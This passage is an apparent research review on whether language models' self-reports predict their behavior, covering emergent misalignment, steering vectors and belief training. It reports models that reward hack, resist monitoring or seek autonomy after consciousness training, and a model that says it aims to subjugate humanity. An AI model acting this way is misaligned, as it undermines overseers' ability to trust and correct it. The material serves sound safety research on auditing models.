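A model's disposition may hardly vary between runs. If V is 0.05, the correlation is only about 0.05. Among models fine-tuned to be harmless or harmful, V might be 4, and the correlation would be 0.8. This may partly explain why self-ratings followed harmfulness fairly well in the GPT-4.1 study but personality scores predicted so little in Han and colleagues' study, where some analyses compared runs of a single model.

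*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) largely avoids this problem by comparing many models. It also replaced the human personality traits with ones derived from how language models answer questions about their own habits, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. People then rated samples of each model's ordinary answers for the same traits.

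The average correlation between a model's self-report and the human ratings was only 0.09. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, so noise in the ratings can't account for most of the gap. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity. For caution, the trait people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less cautious than the average model, while people rated it as much more cautious.

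Another possible reason for the gap is that answers to general personality questions are poor predictors of behavior in specific situations, even for people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about particular behaviors, such as whether they intended to be careful in the card game they were about to play. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between the models' answers and their behavior across three tasks was 0.40, similar to what psychologists find in people. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing about how the models behaved.

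When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, nine of the 11 models no longer showed a reliable positive correlation between their self-reports and their behavior. The average correlation for giving in to a user's opinion fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' self-reports about giving in stayed fairly stable between the two setups, but their behavior changed. The questions had apparently influenced behavior when they were in the same prompt as the task, so agreement within one conversation can come from a model acting on what it has just read. The correlation for honesty, measured by how well a model's confidence held up when it reviewed its answers, fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

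In a test of social stereotypes, by contrast, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias correlated with *more* stereotyped answers, whether the test took place in the same conversation (−0.59) or a separate one (−0.66). Independent outputs would have no correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that a common origin in training drives both the stated intention and the answers, which would resemble the update in the earlier toy example that moved report and action in opposite directions. However, the separate conversations used matching system prompts, so differences between those prompts could also have produced the correlation.

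Self-reports can predict behavior poorly even when the content of the questions matches the task. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements directly into scenarios and found that self-reports predicted the behavior of 25 models poorly.

### Chat answers and agentic behavior

People usually ask a model about its character in a chat. If safety training works better in chats than elsewhere, a model's self-description could improve while its behavior in other settings stays bad.

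In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that safety training improved a misaligned model's chat answers more than its behavior in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes several steps on its own. The model had become broadly misaligned after learning to reward hack, or get high scores in training without doing the intended task, in environments that Anthropic used for production training. The comparison is between behavior in two contexts, not the internal features behind it, and good behavior in a chat is not the same as self-description.

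In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on context without using agentic tasks. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the code training, the rate rose to 25%.

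In another experiment, researchers trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples. With the Python format, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without it. The chat training had removed nearly all measurable misalignment in both contexts, so a large gap between them isn't inevitable.

One of their experiments also measured a simple kind of self-description. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. During training, a system prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The table shows the results when the questions used the same unusual answer format as the biographical examples.

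| System prompt during the test | Says its name is Hitler | Gives misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost never | 6% |
| Same as in training | Almost always | 13% |

The system prompt changed the model's stated identity almost completely but only about doubled its rate of misaligned answers, a large gap between self-description and action. Because the training data contained personal answers in Hitler's voice, this result doesn't show what happens when a model learns only from actions.

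Safety in agentic tasks can also mean carrying out a legitimate request carefully. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested 19 open-weight models on requests that were mostly legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly. For example, one user asked for help deleting files to free up as much disk space as possible. All 19 scored poorly on safety, typically because they acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering more information.

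Plaut suggests that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agentic tasks. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests hasn't necessarily learned to check which files matter, so it could accurately describe itself as refusing harmful requests and still delete the wrong files. When Plaut trained four of the models on agentic safety directly, their scores improved greatly, and 84% of the gain remained after further training for helpfulness.

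Chat-style tests can also fail to distinguish models that behave differently as agents. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), several fine-tuned models had deteriorated by similar amounts on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias, but their rates of agentic misalignment differed clearly.

Researchers could test whether self-description depends on the chat context by asking a model about itself partway through an agentic task. If the model described itself as aligned in a chat but misaligned during the task, its self-description would depend on context in the same way as its behavior. If it described itself as aligned in both but acted harmfully in only one, context alone couldn't explain the mismatch between its self-description and its behavior.

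### Traits, question format or training data

In the Qwen experiment, the harmfulness and self-description questions were all ordinary text prompts, with no tools or code. The difference between chat and agentic settings therefore can't explain why the security model called itself aligned.

Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the security, legal and code datasets strengthened traits that cause harmful behavior but had little effect on traits that affect self-description. This would fit the finding that the medical, legal and security models have similar harmful-behavior directions. But the explanation mostly restates the result unless researchers can identify the traits beforehand. A related explanation, from the persona account, is that the training selects a deceptive character that claims to be harmless. Such a character might write insecure code without warning the user, but openly endorsing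 stereotypes, one of the behaviors the harmfulness test looked for, fits it less well.

The format of the questions affects the size of the gap. The same Qwen models looked like opposites when they chose between descriptions, less different when they rated themselves, and similar when they predicted a judge's score. Contreras likewise found that direct questions and short scenarios about the same tendencies ranked models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

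Harmful training may also change how models answer questionnaires in general. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer questionnaires while playing various characters. Harmful fine-tuning made their answers more extreme, which could help turn a moderate leaning into a choice of 0% or 100%. It also made repeated answers less consistent, which would make such uniform choices less likely. All six Qwen models answered the same questions, so the format could explain the difference between the finance and security models only if their training made them respond to it differently.

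The remaining possible explanation is the training data, since the six datasets differ in source as well as subject. The finance, sports and medical datasets come from a 2025 paper by Turner and colleagues, and the code, security and legal datasets come from two papers that Betley co-wrote. The split between coherent and inverted personas matches this division exactly, so it could depend on how the examples were written, such as how obvious the harm is or how long the answers are, rather than on their subject. Vetter and colleagues found that the form of harmful text affects whether fine-tuning causes misalignment at all, so it could plausibly affect self-description too.

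Researchers could separate the effects of subject and style by rewriting the financial and legal advice datasets in each other's style. If the model trained on the rewritten financial advice still identified as misaligned, the subject would be the more likely cause. If it identified as aligned but remained just as harmful, the style of the examples would be enough to change the model's self-description without changing its behavior. Researchers could then compare the activations of the original and restyled finance models on the same self-description questions, with the subject held constant.

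## Can one internal direction move both the report and the act?

If the same leaning toward risk drives both what a model reports about itself and how it bets, adding a vector that strengthens this leaning should change both.

In the steering study introduced in the first section, Kocielnik and colleagues tried this on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. They did not fine-tune the models, so the results describe aligned models as their developers released them and provide only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

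### Two games and two questionnaires

The models played two games that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. In the Columbia Card Task, the prompt gives the number of loss cards among 32 face-down cards and the value of each gain and loss, and the model answers with how many cards it would turn over. Turning over a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the model answers with how many times it would pump a balloon. Each pump earns money, but if the balloon bursts, all of that money is lost.

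For self-description, the researchers used DOSPERT, a questionnaire about how likely someone would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on a horse race. They also used a 44-item Big Five questionnaire with no questions about risk. They combined its scores to match the profile of human risk-takers, who tend to be more extraverted and open and less agreeable, conscientious and neurotic.

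Instead of sampling answers, the researchers read off the probability of each possible answer. The score for the card game was

log [P(more than 16 cards) / P(16 or fewer)]

They added and subtracted each vector at every token in several middle layers, using h′ = h ± ασv̂, where v̂ has length 1, σ is how much the model's activations normally vary along it, and α is the dose. The vector's effect, called its swing, is the score with +v̂ minus the score with −v̂. For example, if the model gives a 40% chance of turning over more than 16 cards with +v̂ and 20% with −v̂, the swing in log-odds is −0.41 − (−1.39), or 0.98.

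Even a random vector changes the answers a little, so the researchers divided each swing by a control SD, the standard deviation of the swings that random vectors produced in the same model on the same test. If the control SD was 0.1, a swing of 0.98 would be about 10 control SDs. An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 control SDs from the average random-vector swing, in the intended direction.

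### Which vectors moved which output

Of the nine ways of building a vector, two used contrasting instructions about the game, such as "Take maximum risks" and "Be extremely cautious", and two used the model's own choices in the game. Five used descriptions of a person, either as a risk-taker or through Big Five traits, without mentioning the game. Most of the vectors were the average activation for the risky version minus the average for the cautious one.

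The table shows how many effects counted, with one test for each combination of vector, model, and game or questionnaire. Median effects, measured in control SDs, are in parentheses.

| Source of the vector | Behavior | Self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 (0.4 to 0.7) | 31 of 40 (6.6 to 8.9) |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 (42.1) | Weak and inconsistent (1.8) |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 (6.2) | 24 of 32 (6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT) |

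The trait descriptions failed even though some of them closely resembled the task. One described a person who "happily bets a large sum on a single hand of cards", but the vector built from it and similar descriptions didn't make any of the models reliably bolder in the card game. At twice the main dose, it made Qwen more cautious. Raising the dose up to eightfold didn't change the overall pattern, and the average effect of trait descriptions on behavior stayed within the range produced by random vectors.

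Weak steering doesn't explain the pattern either. When the researchers put the same texts in the system prompt, the effects were typically about 11 times as large, but the trait descriptions still changed self-description much more than behavior.

However, the result may be specific to gambling. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering toward personality traits gave outputs an average trait score of 90.8, compared with 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. A trait vector can apparently change how a model writes without changing how many cards it turns over. The balloon results also need some caution, because the models put only about 4% of their probability on answers in the required format, compared with 98% in the card game.

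### Wording cues

Task instructions seem to be the exception, since they changed both outputs. But one of them is to flip as many cards as possible, so a vector built from it could raise the number of cards flipped without changing the model's attitude to risk.

To check this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve vectors for surface cues. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same instruction for few cards, neither of which mentions risk or reward. On its own, this vector had a larger effect on the card game than the instruction to take maximum risks (a swing of 2.9 compared with 1.9).

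They then subtracted all twelve cues from the other vectors. The vectors from the task instructions kept about two-thirds of their effect on self-description but only 32% of their effect on behavior (95% confidence interval 18 to 47%). The remaining effect on behavior was not clearly distinguishable from noise at any dose. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on behavior.

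This shows that the task instructions are weak evidence for a shared disposition, but it may overstate how much of their effect was superficial. In both games, taking more risk means choosing a larger number, so subtracting "many cards" could also remove part of the meaning of "bold". Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the cues may express part of the intended strategy. The gambling questions used with Gemma 3 avoid this problem because the risky option was sometimes A and sometimes B. Repeating the test with those questions would show whether task instructions can move both the report and the act when risk isn't tied to quantity.

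Wording can also inflate the effects on self-description. The Big Five descriptions include "outgoing, energetic, sociable", and one questionnaire item is about being "outgoing, sociable". A vector that makes these words more active could raise agreement with the item without affecting any broader disposition. The trait descriptions kept about two-thirds of their effect after the researchers subtracted the surface cues, but those cues may not cover every such overlap.

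### Removing directions from the vector or from the model

The researchers used the same subtraction to look for content shared by the vectors that change behavior and those that change self-description. The subtraction works like the projection in the first section, except that it edits the steering vector and can remove several directions at once.

If a vector changes behavior through something it shares with the self-report vectors, removing the self-report directions should weaken its effect on behavior. Removing them weakened the effect only slightly. The task instructions kept 97% of their effect on behavior, and the own-choice vectors kept 92%. In the opposite test, the task instructions kept 102% of their effect on self-description after removal of the own-choice directions.

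They also removed directions from the model's activations at every layer and token, leaving the steering vector unchanged. This removes anything that later layers compute along those directions after the steering vector is added. The losses were much larger. Effects on behavior fell to 61% for task instructions and 40% for own choices, and effects on self-description fell to 32–38% for trait descriptions.

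Those figures come from removing other vectors that move the *same* output, so they provide little evidence about the link between self-description and behavior. A more relevant test used the own-choice directions, which strongly affect behavior but hardly affect self-description when added. Removing them reduced the effect of task instructions on self-description to 29%. Steering a model's self-description therefore seems to require a component along the directions that drive its bets. Kocielnik and colleagues report this dependence but don't interpret it.

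The shared processing may have nothing to do with risk. When the researchers removed the twelve surface-cue directions from the activations, steering had almost no effect on the questionnaires, whereas removing twelve random directions left 99% of the effect. Both games and both questionnaires require a numerical answer, so the shared step could be the one that turns an internal state into a number. As the first section explained, nobody disputes this kind of sharing, and an auditor can't use it. Removing the surface-cue directions also shifted the answers without any steering, which suggests that the removal disrupted how the model answers.

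### What a cosine near zero means

The vectors that change behavior were also nearly perpendicular to those that change self-description at every layer where the researchers added them. This is weak evidence for separate pathways, and a simple example shows why.

Suppose an output depends only on the first of three coordinates, so its readout lies along (1, 0, 0). Adding either (1, 3, 0) or (1, 0, 3) changes the output by 1. Each vector has length √10 and their dot product is 1, so their cosine is 0.1. They have the same effect through the same readout, yet they are nearly perpendicular because the largest component of each lies along a different coordinate that doesn't affect the output.

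The removal test can mislead in the same way. Subtracting from (1, 3, 0) its component along (1, 0, 3) gives

(1, 3, 0) − 0.1 × (1, 0, 3) = (0.9, 3, −0.3)

The edited vector keeps 90% of its effect, even though both vectors work through the same feature. When the vectors have equal lengths and equal effects, the share of the effect that remains is 1 minus their cosine, so a cosine of 0.03 would leave 97%. Nearly perpendicular vectors would therefore produce roughly the high figures in the study, whether or not their effects depend on a common feature.

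By contrast, removing the readout direction itself can eliminate most of a steering vector's effect while barely changing its length. Subtracting (1, 0, 0) from (1, 3, 0) leaves (0, 3, 0), which is only 5% shorter but has no effect. Kocielnik and colleagues found something similar in a real model, where one removal shortened a task-instruction vector by 5% and reduced its effect by 59%.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. For small doses, adding αv changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of each score to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then

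J(v + v₀) = Jv

Adding v₀ changes the vector but not its effect, however long v₀ is. Two different methods also produced vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. The two vectors for a trait had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but their measured effects were nearly equal.

That experiment is less convincing than the algebra. The two sentiment vectors in Llama have a cosine of −0.54, so they point in partly opposite directions. They could still have the same effect if only the parts that have no effect were opposed, but they would also look equivalent if both were applied too weakly to change much.

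Other evidence suggests that different vectors can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues found low cosine similarity between retrained vectors, and in the steering study, the task-instruction and own-choice vectors were nearly perpendicular although both changed behavior.

The vectors' selectivity is stronger evidence for separation. If bets and self-ratings both depended only on the first coordinate in the example, any vector that changed one would change the other. But the own-choice vectors had a median effect of 42.1 control SDs on behavior and 1.8 on self-description, so the two outputs can't depend on exactly the same direction at the layers where the researchers added the vectors.

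The two readouts may still overlap somewhat. In the first section's two-dimensional example, the readouts had a cosine of 0.6, but the update (1.6, −1.2) changed only the report because it was chosen to have no effect on the action. The own-choice vectors weren't designed to avoid changing self-description, yet they changed behavior much more than self-description in all four models. This would be unlikely if the two readouts overlapped a lot.

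### Moving the outputs together or in opposition

Kocielnik and colleagues also combined vectors that mainly move behavior with vectors that mainly move self-description. When both vectors pushed toward more risk, or both toward less, behavior and self-description moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When the vectors pushed in opposite directions, behavior and self-description moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69% to 89% depending on the model). A steered model can therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk.

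If a single direction controlled both outputs, an update could not raise the report while lowering the action. Combining pushes along that direction and against it only gives a weaker push one way or the other, so both outputs would still move together. Partly overlapping readouts allow the outputs to move oppositely, as in the earlier example, where the update (1, −2) raised the report and lowered the action.

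The combinations also showed a weak link between self-description and behavior. Some of the vectors for behavior slightly changed self-description in the same direction, and when they did, the two were harder to separate. In Ministral, combinations meant to separate them succeeded 29 percentage points less often than combinations meant to move them together. In Qwen there was no difference, so the strength of the link seems to depend on the model.

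### Why does training on choices change self-description?

These results seem to conflict with the gambling experiments. Wang and colleagues trained a vector only on risky choices, and it changed how Gemma 3 described itself. The own-choice vectors also come from a model's choices and have a very large effect on behavior, but they hardly affect self-description.

The two kinds of vector may represent different things. To build one of the own-choice vectors, Kocielnik and colleagues showed the model 32 versions of the card game and ranked them by how many cards it would turn over. They then subtracted the average activation for the lower half from the average for the upper half. The game varied across these versions, while the model's attitude to risk presumably stayed the same. If the model turns over more cards when a version has few loss cards and large gains, the vector may mostly represent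 how favorable the game is.

A cautious person who learns that a deck contains only one loss card will turn over more cards and still call herself cautious. Similarly, adding a signal for "this deck is safe" could make a model turn over more cards without changing how it describes itself. Training on risky choices, by contrast, rewards the riskier option across many kinds of question, including ones where the original model would have preferred the safe option, so a general preference for risk would help with all of them.

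The own-choice vectors also worked poorly outside the game they came from. On the other game, they had only 7% of the effect of vectors built for that game. One vector from the balloon task changed the balloon score by 1.63 but the card score by 0.03. A general disposition toward risk should carry over between two gambling games better than this, and if the vectors barely affect another game, there is little reason to expect them to affect a questionnaire.

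The variety of the examples could also matter. In the earlier illustration with 230 training questions, each question-specific pull was ten times as strong as the pull along the general risk direction. The general pull was larger in total only because the specific pulls pointed in different directions. If every example comes from the same card game, the specific pulls all point the same way, and their total stays ten times as large as the general total, however many examples there are.

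Another difference is that Wang and colleagues trained their vector with gradient descent, whereas one of the two own-choice methods averages activations. Gradient descent can find a vector that changes choices even if the model's activations rarely vary along it. But this difference in method isn't enough to explain the conflict. Bozoukov and colleagues extracted a vector from the changes made by a trained gambling adapter, without training the vector itself, and it reproduced the adapter's self-descriptions. The source of the activations seems to matter more than the method. Bozoukov and colleagues took activations from a model whose preference had changed, while the own-choice vectors came from a model whose preference had not.

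### Could training build the link?

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen an initially weak connection between behavior and self-description. Training can create links between outputs. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on documents about fictitious characters who each had two unrelated habits. One character explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on answers that showed only one of a character's habits.

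The other, unwanted habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out. It never appeared in models given the same fine-tuning without the documents, or in models given only the documents. The link was fairly specific. When the researchers instead fine-tuned one of the models on a similar habit that the documents didn't describe, the unwanted habit appeared in at most 10% of answers.

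Several of these habits are statements by the model about itself. A model trained to name the owl as its favorite animal also began to name the acacia as its favorite tree, and one trained to show an interest in quantum mechanics began to say its goal was to subjugate humanity. The documents had explicitly paired the two habits, whereas the gambling data contained only choices. Any link between taking risks and calling oneself a risk-taker would have to come from earlier training, perhaps from the many texts in which people who act recklessly are also called reckless.

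The directly trained vector is the best evidence that such a link existed before training. Wang and colleagues left all of Gemma's weights unchanged while they trained the vector, so it must have used connections between choices and self-description that the model already had. Ordinary fine-tuning might strengthen those connections, but that isn't needed to explain this result.

It is therefore more likely that the own-choice vectors missed an existing shared disposition than that fine-tuning had to create one. The trait descriptions may have missed it too, capturing the language of risk-taking more than the disposition. If so, the steering study shows that the two outputs have large separate components, but it does not rule out a common one.

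The studies also differ in ways that could explain some of the conflict. Gemma 3 12B is larger than the four models in the steering study. Wang and colleagues added their vector only at the last token. Their questions were directly about risk, while DOSPERT includes items on sunscreen and keeping a friend's secret.

Testing both kinds of vector in one model would remove these differences. Researchers could train a vector on varied risky choices in Llama-3.1-8B, then measure its effect on the card game and DOSPERT with the same random controls. They could also fine-tune one copy of the model to take risks and another to avoid them, then subtract the two copies' average activations on identical games, so that the games would not contribute to the difference. If these vectors changed both the bets and the DOSPERT answers while the own-choice vector still changed only the bets, the conflict would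 come from what the own-choice vector represents.

To test whether training also strengthens the link, researchers could add the original own-choice vector to the model before and after fine-tuning. Because the vector would be the same both times, a larger effect on self-description afterward, with no similar increase for random vectors, would mean that fine-tuning had changed how the model uses the vector.

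## Does training a model's self-description change what it does?

Training Gemma 3 only on risky choices made it describe itself as risk-seeking. The reverse experiment is to train a model on statements and then measure its actions. The result matters to developers because they often give an assistant its character by training it on examples of how that character talks. If self-description and action depend on the same feature, training either one should usually change both.

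### Descriptions of a named chatbot

*Taken out of context* reported an early version of this experiment in 2023. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 base model on descriptions of chatbots with simple tasks. One chatbot, called Pangolin, speaks German, and another gives the opposite of an adjective. After training on 300 copies of each description, the model was asked to respond as each chatbot. It did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. When they used 300 different paraphrases instead of copies, the score rose to 17%.

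Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they improved much less at behaving as described.

A description can also influence what a model learns later. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the descriptions, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for positive movie reviews written as Pangolin. Answers in German earned about ten times the reward. After 500 steps, the model answered in German 88% of the time. A control model trained on everything except the descriptions of Pangolin never discovered the larger reward.

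These descriptions were about a named chatbot, and the prompts told the model which chatbot to be. To act on a description of itself, a model must also recognize that the description applies to it. The researchers compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't take any until he realizes he is Brad Pitt.

### Training on words or deeds alone

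*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,225 pairs of questions, each with a "word" question and a "deed" question. In one pair, the "word" question is whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. The "deed" question casts the model as a summer camp counselor choosing between an individual obstacle course and a team challenge. Across 12 base and aligned models, the average share of matching answers ranged from 49% to 76%, compared with 50% for random answers.

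The researchers conclude that alignment makes the mismatch worse, but their scores don't clearly support this. In three of the five comparisons between a base model and its aligned version, the aligned version gave matching answers more often. The score that fell in all five compares the probabilities the model gives the two options, and it tends to be higher for indecisive models. If a base model gives option A a probability of 52% on one question and 48% on the other, its answers disagree, but it scores 0.999 out of 1. An aligned model that gives A 95% and 60% scores only 0.86, even though its answers agree.

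Xu and colleagues then trained models on only the word questions or only the deed questions, using the pairs about opinions and non-ethical values. They always trained toward the answer the model had not originally chosen. In both cases, answers to the trained kind of question changed much more often than answers to the other kind, and a substantial share of the other answers moved in the wrong direction. The researchers see this as support for their hypothesis that the knowledge behind words and deeds is not in "a unified space", but they did not look inside the models.

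The training data may partly explain the poor transfer. The researchers reversed each answer separately, so the new answers need not reflect any general preference. A model that first chose cooperation at camp and competition in business would have to learn to choose competition at camp and cooperation in business, and it could learn this one question at a time. Many of the original answers may also have been only slightly more probable than the alternatives, especially in base models. If a model gives an option a 51% probability, almost any further training could flip its answer, which might account for some of the changes in the wrong direction.

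Some of the word questions also make little sense for a language model. One is whether making its parents proud has been one of its main goals in life. A model has no parents, so it may have no disposition for its answer to describe.

Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers matched more often when its training data was more varied. They matched on 71% of pairs when the researchers repeated each training question four times, 74% when they used paraphrases, and 86% when they used newly generated data that put the same beliefs into new situations. But the new situations may have trained the model's actions directly, so the 86% figure is weak evidence that training on statements carries over to actions.

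### Reactions that express one belief

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy, in which a core belief about oneself shapes what a person thinks, notices and does. The researchers had GPT-4o write first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, each reflecting one of six beliefs. Three beliefs were negative (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and three were their opposites. The researchers then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each belief on each of ten aligned models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, using about 343 reactions per belief.

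These reactions fall between self-description and action. They express a view of oneself, but at most 1.2% of them contained a word naming the belief.

The researchers measured self-description with a questionnaire in which the model chose among six replies to a situation, one for each belief. On five kinds of question that the training had not covered, including general statements about oneself, the share of answers that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from about 17%. During training, a system prompt had told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counselor. With a standard assistant prompt or no system prompt, 44% to 88% of the shift remained, so the change depended only partly on that role.

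The researchers also tested actions unrelated to the questionnaire. In one test, they added "I don't know" to the options in factual multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average probability of that answer on questions that both versions of a model answered correctly when the option wasn't available.

| Model | Trained as incapable | Trained as capable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (three training runs) | 9.8–12.9% | 3.1–4.4% |
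| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% |

Copied wording doesn't explain this well. The phrase "I don't know" appeared in 4 of the reactions for "incapable" and 5 of those for "worthless", but the worthless models gave that answer less often relative to their opposites. The worthless models were also less likely than the worthy ones to state a need of their own, such as rest. The researchers had predicted both effects from Beck's theory, and both held in all five sets of adapters they tested.

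The other results were less specific. The models trained as unlovable didn't behave in a clearly distinctive way. Stated confidence and giving up on hard problems changed with any negative belief, while conformity to a user's wrong answer didn't change. All the effects compare a negative belief with its opposite, so the table can't show whether training as incapable raised the use of "I don't know" or training as capable lowered it. The researchers also scored prewritten answers instead of having the models generate text, so these are actions only in a limited sense.

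Stating a belief in the prompt, without any training, reproduced the behavioral effect in 14 of 16 combinations of four tasks and four models. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, where only fine-tuning made the incapable version clearly more likely to answer "I don't know" or to stop after being told its answer was wrong. This suggests that the actions usually follow from the belief rather than from something specific to fine-tuning.

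### Is the belief about the model itself?

The models' judgments about other people changed about as much as their judgments about themselves. Wu and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire to ask about people called Sam and Jordan, and the shifts for self, Sam and Jordan differed by at most 2.4 points. The earlier test with investors and other AI models would show the same pattern if fine-tuning had made a concept more salient everywhere. The training may have made the models more likely to predict incompetence in general.

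Another control supports the same conclusion. The researchers measured how likely each questionnaire reply was after the neutral prompt "Say something" and subtracted that from its score in the questionnaire. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the shift from more than 20 points to 6.1, and the remaining shift no longer distinguished the trained belief from others of the same kind. Most of the shift therefore came from a tendency to produce replies of a certain type, whatever the situation.

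Direct self-ratings were also less specific than the two actions. Negative beliefs lowered the models' overall views of themselves on standard scales of self-esteem, loneliness and self-efficacy, but the scales mostly failed to separate worth, connection and competence. An auditor who used only these scales might not have predicted which model would say "I don't know".

For each belief, the researchers subtracted the original model's average activation from the trained model's on 12 questions about immediate reactions, the kind of response they had trained. Adding this difference to the original model's activations shifted its answers to the five other kinds of question by up to 13.9 points in Llama, 5.8 in Qwen and 7.5 in Gemma, or 30–60% of the effect of training. They also removed from each adapter the part of its weight update that was specific to its belief. In Llama, among answers with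 the same positive or negative tone as the trained belief, the share that matched that belief fell from 51.1% to 44.8%, compared with 49.9% when they removed the part specific to another belief.

But they scored these interventions only on the questionnaire. Training changed both what the model says about itself and some of its actions. Intervening on the direction can change what the model says about itself, but nobody has shown that it changes the actions too. As the first section defines the terms, this is good evidence of a common update but only partial evidence of a common feature.

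### Claims of consciousness

In *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), James Chua and co-workers changed a model's self-description more directly by training GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to say that it is. The model acquired preferences that weren't in the training data. According to Weckauff and colleagues, who reused the 600 training examples, these preferences concerned preserving its identity, resisting monitoring and having autonomy.

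The result depends on keeping such preferences out of the training answers. For example, Chua says that an answer in which the model says it feels angry when someone shuts it down would teach it a preference about shutdown. Training on text the model wouldn't have written itself could also have had an effect. Chua points to a control model that learned to deny consciousness in similarly short answers, but he agrees that more evidence would help rule this out.

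The new preferences may require little new learning. The original GPT-4.1 may already infer that a conscious AI should have more autonomy, in which case training only had to teach it that it is such an AI. One could check this by asking the original model what would be good for a hypothetical conscious AI. If its answers matched the fine-tuned model's preferences, the changed self-description would be serving as a premise in reasoning the model could already do.

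However, a model's stated preferences may not match its actions. For example, a model that says it dislikes monitoring might not switch it off when given the chance.

Weckauff and colleagues trained models on both the consciousness data and the harmful finance, medical and sports datasets, which had produced models that identified as misaligned, and then measured self-description and action. Models trained on claims of consciousness *before* the harmful data rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the harmful data alone, but they gave harmful answers about as often. The consciousness training seems to have changed the models' self-description with little effect on their actions.

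Two other explanations are possible. Harmfulness on the worst-of-ten measure was already near its maximum after training on the harmful data alone, so it had little room to rise if the researchers used that measure here. The consciousness data may also have weakened the model's stock answers about being a harmless assistant, in which case its self-ratings would reflect more of the change caused by the harmful data alone. Similarly, in the earlier example, lowering the assistant identity changed only what the model said about itself.

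When the model was trained on the consciousness data after the harmful data, both harmful answers and self-rated misalignment fell. As controls, the researchers used 600 examples in which the assistant denies consciousness and 600 in which it claims self-awareness. The denials reduced harmful answers about as much as the claims of consciousness did, so claiming consciousness can't explain the reduction. The self-awareness data did not have the same effect, so further training alone doesn't explain it either.

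The researchers suggest that both the claims and the denials might restore the assistant's usual persona because they present it as an AI reflecting on its nature. This doesn't easily explain the self-awareness data, in which the assistant also reflects on itself, unless those examples evoke the usual assistant less strongly.

### Which statements carry over?

| Training data | Action measured | Effect on action |
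|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of named chatbots (*Taken out of context*) | Doing the described task | Rose from 2% to 17% with paraphrases |
| Answers about opinions and values (Xu and colleagues) | Choices in matching situations | Weak, and often in the wrong direction |
| Reactions that express one belief (Wu and colleagues) | Saying "I don't know", stating a need | Clear and as predicted |
| Claims of consciousness, before harmful training (Weckauff and colleagues) | Harmful answers | Almost none |

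Training on reactions to situations carried over best. These reactions cover many events but express a single belief, so a change in that belief would help the model predict all of them. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the reactions with ones that expressed a different belief, the effect on the questionnaire became less specific than when they used neutral replacements. The reversed answers in the study by Xu and colleagues did not share an underlying belief.

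Reactions are also closer to actions than value statements are. A model that has learned to react to a setback by giving up has already learned something like refusing to guess. The consciousness data were consistent too, but there is no obvious reason a conscious assistant would give worse financial advice, so the lack of transfer may only mean that the claim and the action were unrelated.

The effect of training a model on plain trait claims is less clear. In Wu and colleagues' tests, adding a single sentence to the prompt that stated the belief was often enough to change what the models did. But in Han and colleagues' study, telling a model to be agreeable hardly changed how often it gave in to users. Neither result involves training on trait claims.

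A fairer comparison would train copies of one model on equal amounts of data, with the same belief expressed differently for each copy. One copy could learn from sentences such as "I am not good at things", another from value statements about effort and ability, and a third from reactions to setbacks. The researcher would then compare how often each copy answers "I don't know" to questions it can answer. If only training on the reactions changed this rate, the form of the data would matter more than the belief.

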